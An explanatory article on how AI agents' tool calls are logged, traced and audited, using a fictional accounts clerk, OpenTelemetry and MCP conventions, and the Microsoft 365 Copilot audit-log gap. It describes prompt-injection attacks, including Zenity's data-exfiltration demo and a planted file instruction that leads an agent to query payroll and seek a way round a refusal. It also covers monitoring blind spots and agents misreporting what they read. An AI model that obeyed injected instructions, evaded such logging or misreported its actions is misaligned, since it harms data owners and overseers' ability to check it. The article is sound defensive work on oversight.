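# Monitoring the tool calls of AI agents: what is logged, how it is tied to a person, and what can be reconstructed

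## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and where can it be recorded?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by choosing actions as well as producing text. The model acts through tools, which are functions that developers provide for actions such as querying a database or sending an email. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, called a tool call, containing the tool's name and the values to use. Other software then carries out the request. Monitoring tool calls means recording these requests and their results, and examining the record during or after the task to establish what the agent did, with which data and for whom.

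The agent's final answer is a poor substitute for such a record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, points out that even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, or where a failure began. An agent that reports "I have emailed the suppliers" may have read one table or fifty to do so.

### The tool-call cycle

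In a fictional example, an accounts clerk named Ana asks her company's agent to find the overdue invoices and email the suppliers to say when the company will pay. The agent makes three tool calls. It queries the accounts database for unpaid invoices past their due date, reads a file with the company's standard wording for late payments, and sends one email to the suppliers concerned.

The program around the model, which executes its tool calls and returns the results to it, is the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. For Ana's database query, the cycle runs like this:

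1. The harness sends the model Ana's instruction, together with a list of the available tools and a schema for each, which specifies the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The model responds with a tool call:

```
{"name": "query_database",
 "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date
   FROM invoices WHERE paid = FALSE AND due_date < CURRENT_DATE"}}
```

3. The harness extracts the name and arguments, checks them and runs the query. The check may be as light as confirming that the tool exists, or it may involve a list of forbidden operations or a prompt that asks Ana for approval.
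4. The harness adds the result, here twelve invoices from four suppliers, to the model's context, which is the text that the model processes when it produces its next output.
5. The model produces the next call, to read the file, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer that contains no further call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same loop and stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. It also contains a detail that matters for record-keeping. In step 4 the harness does not send the result alone. It sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the result. Ana's task therefore takes four requests to the model for three tool calls, and the fourth request contains nearly the whole task. (A model can also put several calls into one response, in which case there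 are fewer requests than this.)

The developer's own software runs most tools, as in Ana's case. A few, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, which send the developer's harness an account of what ran and what came back. A company that uses one of these tools therefore depends on Anthropic for its record of the call.

Even when the company runs the tools itself, the harness often doesn't contain their code. It passes the call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic released MCP in 2024 to replace custom connections. According to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had required its own connection. A company may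 also place a gateway between the harness and the tool servers. Tool calls pass through the gateway, which can record or refuse them.

### Log entries, spans, traces and transcripts

The simplest record of a tool call is a log entry, a note that a program writes when something happens, usually with the time. An example is "09:14:03 query completed, 12 rows". On a busy system, a single log holds thousands of these entries from unrelated tasks, and nothing in this one connects it to Ana.

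A span has more structure. *Traces*, part of the documentation for OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, describes a span as the record of one operation, with a start time, an end time and named attributes. It also has a trace ID and, unless it is the first, or root, span, the ID of a parent span. Spans with the same trace ID make up a trace, which describes the path of one request through the software. In Ana's case, the root span could cover the whole task from her instruction to the final answer, with seven child spans for the four model requests and three tool calls.

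These spans can come from different programs on different machines. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes traces whose events cross process, network and security boundaries. Each program has to pass the trace ID to the next to keep the spans in one trace. If the company's tool server discards the ID, it may still log the query correctly, but the entry won't be part of Ana's trace and someone will have to find it another way.

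A transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, sometimes with the model's reasoning. It is usually the easiest record to read because it follows the order of the conversation and includes the text of the calls. It can differ from what the model had in its context, because many harnesses replace older turns in the context with a summary during long tasks (compaction). Shah and Kathrotia describe an arrangement in which the full transcript stays in separate storage. An investigator who has only the last request to the model may find a summary in place of the original query.

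Transcripts can also lack timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through an automatic policy monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Such a transcript would show the order of Ana's three calls, but not the minute the query ran, which one needs to find the same query in the database's own log.

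The vocabulary is still unsettled. Wang and colleagues use "agent traces" for everything a run generates or consumes, including instructions, retrieved documents and messages between agents. Traces in this sense are closer to a transcript than to a set of linked spans.

### The observation points

Ana's query passes through several programs, and possibly several companies, on its way to the invoices and back. Each place on that path where someone can make a record is an observation point. The table lists these points in order, starting from the model, and shows what a record at each one can contain in a typical setup. The record exists only if someone turned logging on.

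| Observation point | What a record can contain of Ana's query | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The call as the model produced it, including the SQL text; the tool's schema; the result that the harness sent back | Whether the query ran as written; rows that the harness removed; the database account |
| Harness | Ana's instruction, the call, any check or approval, the result, the time | What the tool server did after it received the call |
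| Gateway | The call and result in transit; the program that sent the call; any refusal | Ana's instruction, unless the harness passes it on; calls that take another route |
| Tool server | The call as it arrived, the statement that the server sent to the database, the rows or error that came back | The reason for the call; calls to other tool servers |
| Operating system and network | The process that opened a connection to the database, with the time, the address and the volume of data | The SQL and the rows, if the connection is encrypted; the task behind the connection |
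| Data source (the database) | The statement that the database ran, the account, the time | Ana's name, if the tool server uses its own account; what the agent did with the rows |

The provider's record is fairly full because each request repeats the conversation so far. But the provider receives tool results only as the harness returns them, so if the harness cuts a list of twelve invoices to ten to save space, the provider's copy has ten.

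If a company could record at only one point, the harness would be the natural choice, because both Ana's instruction and the agent's call are available there. Shah and Kathrotia argue that audit evidence "is produced or lost" in the harness. They propose first placing a recorder in the harness's tool execution path and storing each call with its arguments, the approval or permission behind it, and a timestamp. They want ordinary code to write the record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

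How much the harness record reveals depends on the tool. From a call to `query_database`, a reader can tell a good deal about what will happen next. Many agents also have a general tool for running shell commands. Ana's agent could use it to write and run a short script that connects to the database directly. The harness would then record the command and whatever the script printed. If the script also opened a payroll file and printed nothing from it, the evidence would be in the operating system's records, if the company keeps them. Shah and Kathrotia's design records much more than tool calls, but they still count unlogged side channels among its open problems.

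Gateways have become somewhat easier to build for MCP traffic. In the sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 version, the request type and tool name appear in the HTTP headers, the short lines that precede the body of a web request. A gateway can therefore count calls by tool, or block a tool entirely, without opening the body. It still has to read the body to record Ana's SQL, because the arguments are there. The sample identifies the software that sent the call ("my-app", version 1.0) but no human user. The same version removed the session header, which a gateway could have used to group requests from one connection, so it now needs another identifier to do this.

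The database's log, at the end of the path, is the best evidence of what the database did. Suppose that the tool server adds a limit of 100 rows to every query. The database log would then show the query that ran, including the limit, which would be missing from the transcript. But tool servers often log in with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. When they do, the entry for Ana's query looks the same as the entry for a colleague's.

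Recording calls at two points is especially useful because the records can be checked against each other. A call in the harness log with no matching statement in the database log suggests that something failed or intervened on the way. A statement in the database log under the agent's account with no matching call in the harness log is more worrying, because either the agent reached the database by a route that the harness does not record or someone else is using the account.

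### Why defenders record tool calls

Security teams have the most developed case for keeping these records. *ATLAS* (2020), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, includes a defence called "AI Telemetry Logging" (AML.M0024). MITRE added it in March 2025 and last revised it in June 2026. It calls for logs of the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also calls for logs of the intermediate steps of actions and decisions, data access and tool use, installation commands, and the agent's identity. The entry is a few sentences long and does not specify where on the path to record or in what format.

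MITRE gives two reasons. One is that people who monitor the logs can detect an attack and limit the damage. Prompt Risk DB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists the attacks the defence is meant to help against, including the theft and destruction of data through an agent's own tools. A demonstration elsewhere in ATLAS closely resembles Ana's case. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and sent it emails containing prompt injections, text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent retrieved private customer records and sent them out with its email tool. Microsoft has since fixed the issue, and Zenity's prompts no longer work. But a legitimate run for Ana also consists of a data lookup followed by an email, so only the details of the calls, such as which records were retrieved and who received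 them, would distinguish it from such an attack.

The other reason given is that logging deters adversaries who want to stay undetected from using a company's AI resources at all. This is plausible, but the entry cites no evidence for it. It is easier to show that logs are useful after the fact. When the security company Sysdig investigated criminals who were using stolen credentials to run cloud-hosted models, it drew on provider-side logs from Amazon's model service. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for a single model.

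In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published similar guidance for organisations that build or use agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies advise organisations to log agents' tool use, with human-readable results, and to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can check an agent's reports against system logs.

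The agencies also warn that tools may operate outside an organisation's monitoring. For example, if an outside company runs the mail service that sends Ana's email, the harness can record that the agent asked for a message to four addresses and that the tool returned "sent". Any record of whether the message reached all four suppliers would be in the mail company's logs, which Ana's employer may have no right to see.

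## What does the record of one tool call contain?

Suppose that one of Ana's four suppliers complains that her email disclosed another company's unpaid invoices. To explain this, an investigator needs to know what the agent asked the database for, what came back and what went into the email. That is possible only if the company's software stored the right fields for each call. A full record would have these:

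| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Start time and duration | When did the call run, and which entries in other logs could belong to it? |
| Tool name and type | What kind of action did the agent take? |
| Tool-call ID | Which request by the model led to this action? |
| Agent ID and version | Which software acted? |
| Conversation ID | What else did the user and the agent do in the same exchange? |
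| Trace ID and parent span ID | Which task did the call belong to, and which step started it? |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? |
| Result | What did the agent receive, and so what could it have passed on? |
| Error | Did the call fail, and how? |
| Policy decision | Who or what allowed or refused the call? |

The arguments and the result are the payload, and the other fields are metadata.

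The record needs several IDs because each connects it to something different. The tool-call ID comes with the model's response and lets the harness match each result to its call when the response contains several calls. The same ID appears in the transcript, so an investigator can use it to find the conversation around a span. A trace ID usually covers one task, while a conversation ID can cover many. If Ana comes back after lunch and asks the agent to write to a fifth supplier, her request starts a new trace in the same conversation.

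The harness and the database run on different machines, so their clocks may differ. On a busy system, a two-second difference could lead an investigator to match Ana's call to someone else's query. If the harness starts timing the call before it asks Ana for approval, the recorded duration also includes the time she took to answer.

### The execute_tool span

If a company invents its own names for these fields, other companies' software can't interpret them. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the attributes on a span. The project's working group on generative AI started in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database company Greptime. The group first covered calls to models and later added agents and tools.

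The main convention for tool calls is the `execute_tool` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for it, at four requirement levels:

- **Required:** `gen_ai.operation.name`, with the value `execute_tool`.
- **Required if the call ended in an error:** `error.type`, a short category such as `timeout`.
- **Recommended:** `gen_ai.tool.name` and, if available, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.description` and `gen_ai.tool.type`.
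- **Opt-in:** `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`.

OpenTelemetry requires only one attribute on a tool call's span, the one that identifies it as a tool call. A reader can usually still learn the tool's name, because OpenTelemetry also puts it in the span's name, as in `execute_tool query_database`.

OpenTelemetry suggests three values for the tool type: `function` for a tool that client-side software runs, `extension` for one that calls outside services from the agent's side, and `datastore` for one that queries external data. Ana's query could reasonably be a `function` or a `datastore`, and two developers might choose differently, so someone searching for database access would do better to search by tool name.

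By default, the span contains neither the SQL nor the invoices. OpenTelemetry warns that both payload attributes may contain sensitive information. *Inside the LLM Call*, its introduction for developers, lists tool calls and tool results among the content that software records in full only when someone opts in. OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the model's instructions, inputs and outputs: record none of them, put them on the spans, or store them separately and put a reference on the span. It recommends separate storage for production systems where the data is sensitive or the volume is high, partly because the company can then restrict access to the content without restricting access to the traces. Greptime reports that most teams end up storing the content separately in production, but gives no figures. An investigator then needs both stores, and if the company deletes the content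 sooner than the spans, the spans will refer to content that no longer exists.

Tool payloads can also enter the record through the conversation history that the harness sends with each request to the model. OpenTelemetry has a separate opt-in attribute for this history, `gen_ai.input.messages`, and the project's example includes a tool call with its arguments, followed by the tool's result. A company that leaves the two tool attributes off but records the message history will therefore store Ana's SQL and all twelve invoices on the span for the next model request. This helps an investigator, but whoever decided that the company shouldn't keep this data may not expect it.

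The agent ID and the conversation ID are recorded on a separate span, `invoke_agent`, rather than among the eight attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines this span for the agent's run as a whole. In Ana's case it would be the root span, with the tool calls below it. An investigator who finds the span for the database query has to follow the parent span ID to learn which agent made the call. If the root span is missing, perhaps because the harness crashed before sending it, the trace doesn't show which agent made the query. Copying both IDs onto every tool span avoids this problem, and OpenTelemetry explicitly allows developers to do so with the conversation ID.

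Programs that create spans without extra work by the developer (automatic instrumentation) may not cover tools that a company has written itself, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for these by hand. If nobody does, Ana's trace will show four requests to the model with unexplained gaps between them.

### Calls that go through MCP

When the harness passes a call to a tool server, both programs can record it, but their spans are linked only if the harness sends the trace ID with the call. According to Greptime, version 1.39 of the conventions added MCP spans that address this.

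The connection works through a short string that the harness adds to its request. The Model Context Protocol project has documented where the string goes, with a weather tool as its example. Ana's request would look like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 42, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "query_database",
   "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date ..."},
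   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-4b1f0c9a7e2d48d3a6c5902e71fb83d4-9c3e51d07ab2f648-01"}}}
```

The string follows a World Wide Web Consortium standard and has four parts, in order: the version of the format (00), the trace ID, the ID of the harness's span, and a flag indicating that the harness is recording the trace. The tool server creates its own span with the same trace ID and lists the harness's span as the parent. An investigator who opens Ana's trace then sees the server's record of the query directly below the harness's.

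The string is optional, however: the Model Context Protocol project only specifies its format for harnesses that send it.

OpenTelemetry also defines four attributes specific to MCP: the method (`tools/call` for Ana's query), the protocol version, the address of a resource such as a file or a database schema, and the session ID. The session ID has become less dependable because the July 2026 version of MCP removed the session header, but an investigator can tell from the protocol version whether to expect one.

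The name of a span depends on which instrumentation the company installed. An MCP span is normally called `tools/call query_database`, while a span from the general conventions is called `execute_tool query_database`. If both kinds of instrumentation are active in the harness, the MCP instrumentation is supposed to add its attributes to the existing span instead of creating a duplicate. In Greptime's example of a client span, `gen_ai.operation.name` is `execute_tool` even though the span's name begins with `tools/call`, so a search by that attribute would find both kinds of span.

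### Version and stability

These conventions are still unstable. OpenTelemetry used to publish them with its conventions for databases, web requests and other software, but it created a separate repository for generative AI and MCP on 5 May 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now contains only a notice that the project no longer maintains the text there. The definitions moved in June, with version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. On 21 August the new repository had no official release, and its status was "Development", which means that names and structures can still change.

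Greptime argued in May that the core concepts had settled and that building on them was "a reasonable bet". That seems fair for the `execute_tool` span. At the time of the move, the tool attributes in the project's list were the same payload, name, type, description and ID fields as in the eight-attribute set described above. But both companies sell products that use the conventions, and Wang still advises developers to pin the version they use and test what their software emits.

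Old versions also remain in use. OpenTelemetry asks the makers of existing instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change its default output, so developers have to request the newer attributes through a setting. According to Greptime's version history, version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model provider, and version 1.38 added the details of tool calls. A company may therefore have one agent whose spans can contain arguments and another whose spans have no standard place for them. It may also have to search for the same provider under two attribute names.

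### No attribute for the human user

The conventions don't define a field for the person the agent is working for, in this case Ana. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes for generative AI, has 50 current entries, including the random seed and the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning, but none of them identifies her. The four MCP attributes don't either.

The fields that come closest to identifying a person are the agent's name, ID and version, but these identify software. TinyFish, an AI company, points out in a commentary on the conventions that a developer can use them to trace a failure to a particular build of the agent, but an auditor can't use them to find out who authorised it. The conversation ID can lead to Ana if a separate table links conversations to users.

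The list also has no attribute for a policy decision. A span can show that a query ran without showing whether Ana approved it, a standing rule allowed it, or nothing checked it. Developers can add custom attributes for both purposes, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

### A full record of Ana's query

With the opt-in attributes switched on and the missing fields added, the harness's record of the database query could look like the simplified version below. OpenTelemetry sends spans in a more verbose format. The names that begin with `example.` are the company's own.

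```
{
  "name": "execute_tool query_database",
  "trace_id": "4b1f0c9a7e2d48d3a6c5902e71fb83d4",
  "span_id": "9c3e51d07ab2f648",
  "parent_span_id": "1f7a60c2e94bd835",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:02.871Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:03.012Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "query_database",
    "gen_ai.tool.type": "datastore",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Rk2",
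    "gen_ai.agent.id": "accounts-agent",
    "gen_ai.agent.version": "2.3.0",
    "gen_ai.conversation.id": "conv_5107",
    "mcp.method.name": "tools/call",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "sql": "SELECT supplier, email, amount, due_date
        FROM invoices WHERE paid = FALSE
        AND due_date < CURRENT_DATE"},
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "row_count": 12,
      "rows": [
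        {"supplier": "Norbury Paper",
         "email": "accounts@norbury.example",
         "amount": 1840.00, "due_date": "2026-09-18"},
        ... 11 more rows ...]},
    "example.user.id": "ana",
    "example.policy.decision": "allow",
    "example.policy.source": "rule: accounts-read-only"
  }
}
```

The record has no `error.type` because the query succeeded. The duration, 141 milliseconds, is the difference between the two times. The policy source shows that a standing rule allowed the query and that Ana did not approve it herself, which could matter if she later says she never saw it.

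This record partly explains the supplier's complaint. The query returned invoices from all four suppliers in one result, as it should have. The record of the third call, which includes the email's text and recipients, would show whether the agent put all the invoices into the same message.

### What is lost when only metadata remains

Under the default settings, this record would omit the arguments and the result. It would show only that an agent called `query_database` at 09:14 and that the call took 141 milliseconds and didn't fail. A query for every employee's salary could leave the same record, apart from the IDs and perhaps the duration.

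The loss is greater for the task as a whole. Ana's three calls are recorded only as a database query, a file read and an email. Her task can't be distinguished from an attack like Zenity's by that sequence, because the SQL and the recipient's address are both payload.

An investigator can still learn some things from metadata. If Ana's trace contained a call to `delete_file`, the tool name alone would be a reason to investigate, since nothing in her request required deleting a file. The order of the calls can also rule things out. For example, data that the agent first retrieved at 09:20 can't have been in an email it sent at 09:15. And if the database keeps its own log of statements, the investigator may be able to find the SQL there using only the time of the call.

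A company that can't store the payloads of tool calls, usually for privacy reasons, can recover some of the lost information by giving its agents narrower tools. For example, `list_overdue_invoices` takes no arguments, so the tool's name alone describes a call almost completely.

The harness could also store only part of the result, such as the number of rows and the names of the columns without the values. For Ana's query, that would show that the agent received twelve rows with email addresses and amounts, but not which suppliers they concerned. The harness could also truncate long content, which OpenTelemetry permits for messages. The record should then state that something is missing, because a reader could otherwise mistake a result cut to its first ten rows for the full result of a query that returned ten.

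### What three implementations record

Existing software differs in how much of this it provides. OpenTelemetry's instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library is the most mature of its kind, according to Greptime. A developer can switch it on with one line of code but has to enable the capture of prompts and responses separately. It records requests sent through the library, so if Ana's company used only this instrumentation, it would get spans for the four model requests. The first span could show that the model stopped to call a tool, because the reason for stopping is a recommended attribute. The query itself would need its own span, because it runs outside the library, in the harness or on the tool server.

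Wang describes two TrueFoundry products that record calls at other points. The company's AI Gateway exports traces of its traffic, using OpenTelemetry's attribute names alongside some of its own. For MCP calls, its dashboard shows servers, tools, failures and response times. TrueFoundry keeps request content in its own attributes, including `tfy.input` and `tfy.output`. The "Exclude Request Data" setting removes these from exported spans but keeps token counts, response times and model details. The setting's name suggests that the gateway exports the content by default, whereas OpenTelemetry does not. Wang also cautions that the setting covers only these fields, so a company still has to check its other attributes for sensitive content.

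The other product, TrueForge, is a harness that organises its records by agent, session, turn and event. Its events include tool responses and approvals, so it can record the policy decision, which OpenTelemetry's list has no place for. Wang doesn't claim that TrueForge emits the latest OpenTelemetry attributes, but suggests that developers instrument it or match its events to the gateway's traces. For Ana's query, someone would have to make sure that the gateway's record includes an identifier from the TrueForge session, so that the approval can be matched to the call.

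Companies with products to sell wrote these descriptions of what the software can record. The records a particular company has depend on its settings.

### Why refused and failed calls need records

It might seem enough to record the calls that did something. But suppose that the file with the standard wording contains a planted instruction to include salary data in the email. The agent obeys and tries a second query, which the harness refuses:

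```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:09.330Z",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "query_database",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Rk5",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
    "sql": "SELECT name, salary FROM payroll"},
  "example.policy.decision": "deny",
  "example.policy.source": "rule: no-payroll-access"
}
```

The record of the refusal may be the best evidence in the trace that something was wrong with the file, even though no data left the payroll table. It also helps an investigator interpret later calls. If the agent next runs a shell command that opens a connection to the same database, the investigator has reason to suspect that it was looking for a way around the refusal. Without that record, the command might look routine.

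Refused calls can easily go unrecorded. OpenTelemetry defines the `execute_tool` span as a description of tool execution and gives no instructions for calls that never run. If the instrumentation starts a span only when the tool starts, a refused call leaves no span. The model's request would still be in the transcript, if the company keeps one. The harness therefore has to write the record when it allows or refuses the call. A gateway that can refuse calls has to do the same, since the harness may receive only a report that the call failed. The record should also distinguish refusals from technical failures. OpenTelemetry allows custom values for `error.type`, so a developer could enter `policy_denied` there, but a separate field for the decision would also cover the calls that someone allowed.

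Failed calls can look like successes. In MCP, a tool server can report that a tool failed by sending a response that succeeds at the protocol level but contains the marker `isError: true`. For example, if the database rejects Ana's query because the service account lacks permission, the tool server can return the rejection in such a response. Monitoring software that looks only for protocol errors will count this call as successful. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, claims that the protocol layer does not report most failures of MCP servers, and mentions timeouts on local connections as another example.

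Even a correctly marked failure may lack detail. The value of `error.type` should come from a small set of categories so that people can count the errors in each, and OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute only for successful calls. A message such as "permission denied for table payroll" therefore belongs in neither attribute, although it names the table that the agent tried to read. Developers can put the message in the span's status, which can include a short description.

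Finally, a failed call may have had an effect. If the connection to the mail service times out after the service has accepted Ana's email, the harness records an error even though the suppliers receive the message. If the agent then tries again, they receive it twice. When the model makes the second attempt, the two calls have different tool-call IDs. When the harness retries on its own, both attempts may share one ID. Unless the harness records each attempt separately, the log will then show only one of the two emails.

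## How can one tell which data an agent queried?

A call to `query_database` can return one email address or a whole table. Both of these statements would reach the database under the same tool name:

```
SELECT email FROM invoices WHERE invoice_id = 20418
SELECT * FROM invoices
```

What an investigator needs beyond the tool name depends on the question. Table names are enough to tell whether Ana's agent queried the payroll data, but answering the supplier who complained about the email requires the rows themselves.

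### Six levels of detail

The table lists what a record can reveal about Ana's query, from the least detail to the most.

| Level of detail | For Ana's query | Observation point that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `query_database` | Harness, gateway or tool server |
| Data source | The live accounts database, not the archive or a test copy | Tool server, whose settings contain the database's address; network records |
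| Query text | The SQL | Harness, for the SQL that the model wrote; tool server or database, for the SQL that ran |
| Objects touched | The `invoices` table and five of its columns | Database |
| Rows or documents returned | Twelve invoices from four suppliers | Tool server |
| Content that entered the model's context | The invoices as text, after any cuts | Harness or model provider |

The query text alone is often not enough to work out later which rows a query returned. Ana's query asks for invoices that are unpaid and past their due date on the current day. If someone runs it again in November, the company will have paid some of the twelve and others will have become overdue. To recover the original result, the investigator would need a copy of the database from that morning.

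The number of rows returned can also understate how much data the database read. A query for the average salary returns one row, but the database reads every salary to compute it.

### Database queries

OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording database queries are separate from its conventions for AI agents and apply to any program that queries a database, including a tool server. Its *Semantic conventions for database client spans* marks the database conventions as stable, apart from stated exceptions, unlike the agent conventions. A tool server that uses an ordinary database library may therefore produce usable spans even if its developer never considered agent monitoring.

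These spans can contain the query text, though not always the values in it. One of OpenTelemetry's examples is `SELECT * FROM wuser_table where username = ?`, with a question mark in place of the username. Programs often send a query and its values separately, partly so that the database can't run a value as a command. If Ana's tool server sent `SELECT email FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`, the span would show that the agent looked up a supplier's email address, but not which supplier's.

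OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations* lists both the values and the number of rows returned as opt-in. There is a good case for turning on the row count, since it reveals little about anyone and would distinguish the two statements at the start of this section.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client metrics* advises developers not to extract a table name from the query text if the database allows one query to use several tables, as SQL databases do. A program that kept only the first name would record a query combining `invoices` with `payroll` only under `invoices`. OpenTelemetry also defines a short query summary, which can include more than one table, as in `INSERT shipping_details SELECT orders`.

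The database's own audit log is better evidence of which tables and views were queried. For example, an agent might query `supplier_overview`, a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table. The harness record contains only the view's name. The database has to open the tables behind the view to run the query, so its log can list them, including one with the suppliers' bank details. What the log includes depends on the product and the settings. Some databases log only the statement, and some log nothing until an administrator turns auditing on.

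The database log usually doesn't contain the returned rows, and the right entry can be hard to find on a busy system. The tool server can make that entry easier to find by adding the trace ID to the SQL as a comment. The database ignores the comment when it runs the query but can keep it in the log.

### Document retrieval

Ana's agent read the standard wording from a file whose location it knew. Suppose instead that it had to look for the wording among 8,000 company documents. It would probably use a retrieval system, which compares a question with an index of the documents and returns the best matches. OpenTelemetry added a span for this step in version 1.40 of its conventions, according to Greptime. A simplified example for Ana's task would be:

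```
{
  "name": "retrieval company-documents",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "retrieval",
    "gen_ai.data_source.id": "company-documents",
    "gen_ai.retrieval.query.text": "standard wording for late payment",
    "gen_ai.retrieval.documents": [
      {"id": "doc_311", "score": 0.94},
      {"id": "doc_087", "score": 0.81},
      {"id": "doc_542", "score": 0.79}]
  }
}
```

Unlike the `execute_tool` span, this span identifies the data source even under default settings, because OpenTelemetry requires the data source ID whenever it applies. The query text and the list of documents are opt-in. The ID should be the one the AI system uses, which may differ from the name used by the people who run the underlying database. OpenTelemetry lets developers add the ordinary database attributes to connect the two.

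Each entry in the list should have at least a document ID and a relevance score, but the text and version number are optional. If someone edits `doc_311` after the agent retrieves it, an investigator who opens it later will see wording that the agent never received. A company can guard against this by also recording the version number or a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes when the text does.

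The answer also depends on what counts as accessing a document. In this example, the system searched 8,000 documents, any of which could have come back, but a log with 8,000 entries for one question would be useless. The system returned three documents, the harness might pass only the top two to the model, and the agent's answer might cite only one. An investigator who is worried that confidential text left the document store would need to examine all three returned documents, but the model could have used only the two that entered its context.

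The citation is the weakest evidence of the four because the model writes it. Wang and colleagues divide the links in an agent's record by origin: software can log them as they happen (instrumented), a person or a model can judge them afterwards (inferred), or the agent can assert them itself (declared). A citation is a declared link. The agent may cite a passage it didn't use or leave out one it did. Even a relevant cited passage may not support the claim attached to it.

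The logs of the system that stores the original files may be of little help, because a retrieval system often answers from its own index. That index can contain copies of the text, so the agent can receive a document's content without anyone opening the original file.

### Web pages and files

When an agent reads a web page, the harness can record the address, but the page may change within the hour, and some sites send different content to different visitors. Only a saved copy of the response shows what the agent read. The address itself can also contain data. If an agent puts a supplier's name and debt in a search address, it sends them to an outside company, even though the harness logs the call as a read.

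When an agent reads a file, the path is usually one of the arguments, but the path alone doesn't show how much the agent received, because a tool may return only the first few hundred lines of a long file. A shell command can open many more files than its output shows. If Ana's agent searches a shared folder for "late payment", the command may open 600 files and print three lines. The harness would record the three lines, and the operating system would record the 600 opened files. Both records are correct, but an investigator who counts the files that the agent "accessed" will get very different answers from them.

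### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's own files, emails and chats. When it uses a file to answer someone, Microsoft's audit log should name the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted the file.

Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes how Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log recording the access, depending on how the user worded the request. He found the gap by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, and he concluded that ordinary users had probably caused it by accident too.

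The flaw concealed legitimate access to files. It didn't give users access to additional files, because Copilot can use only what the signed-in user may already see. The concealment is still serious. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor.

He found the problem on 4 July and reported it immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, and Microsoft later told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. The fix could have come much sooner, since Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, as heise's *AI assistant* also reports.

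Microsoft's account comes from messages that Korman quotes. The company first told him that it would not assign a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because customers had nothing to install. When he objected that this contradicted its published policy, it replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that the second explanation fits the policy, which he disagrees with. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

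The lack of notice is worse for an investigator than the lack of a CVE number, because someone who doesn't know about the gap may search a log from before the fix, find no mention of a file and conclude that nobody read it through Copilot. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft repaired the older entries.

The fix seems to work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test with the kind of request that had caused the problem, and the audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. This was a single test, but someone outside Microsoft ran it. The tester also found that the compliance records, which Microsoft stores in the user's mailbox, now list the files consulted alongside an encoded copy of the exchange.

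The audit records can now be quite detailed. For each resource, Microsoft lists fields for its name, location and sensitivity label, the action (such as read or modify), whether the action succeeded, any policy that blocked it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the resource. The records contain IDs for the user's request and Copilot's response, but not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft left the text out for privacy and security.

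Even with complete records, an investigator has to know where to look:

- A file that Copilot reads appears under a Copilot event. A search for ordinary file-access events will miss it.
- In one of the examples in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, a user works with Copilot in an open Word document. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears only in a separate field for the user's context.
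- For meetings, Microsoft's *MC720180* (2024) announced that the log would link to the video recording. The link identifies the meeting but not which part of the discussion Copilot used.
- If Copilot searched the web, the record contains the value `BingWebSearch`. The value doesn't identify the pages.

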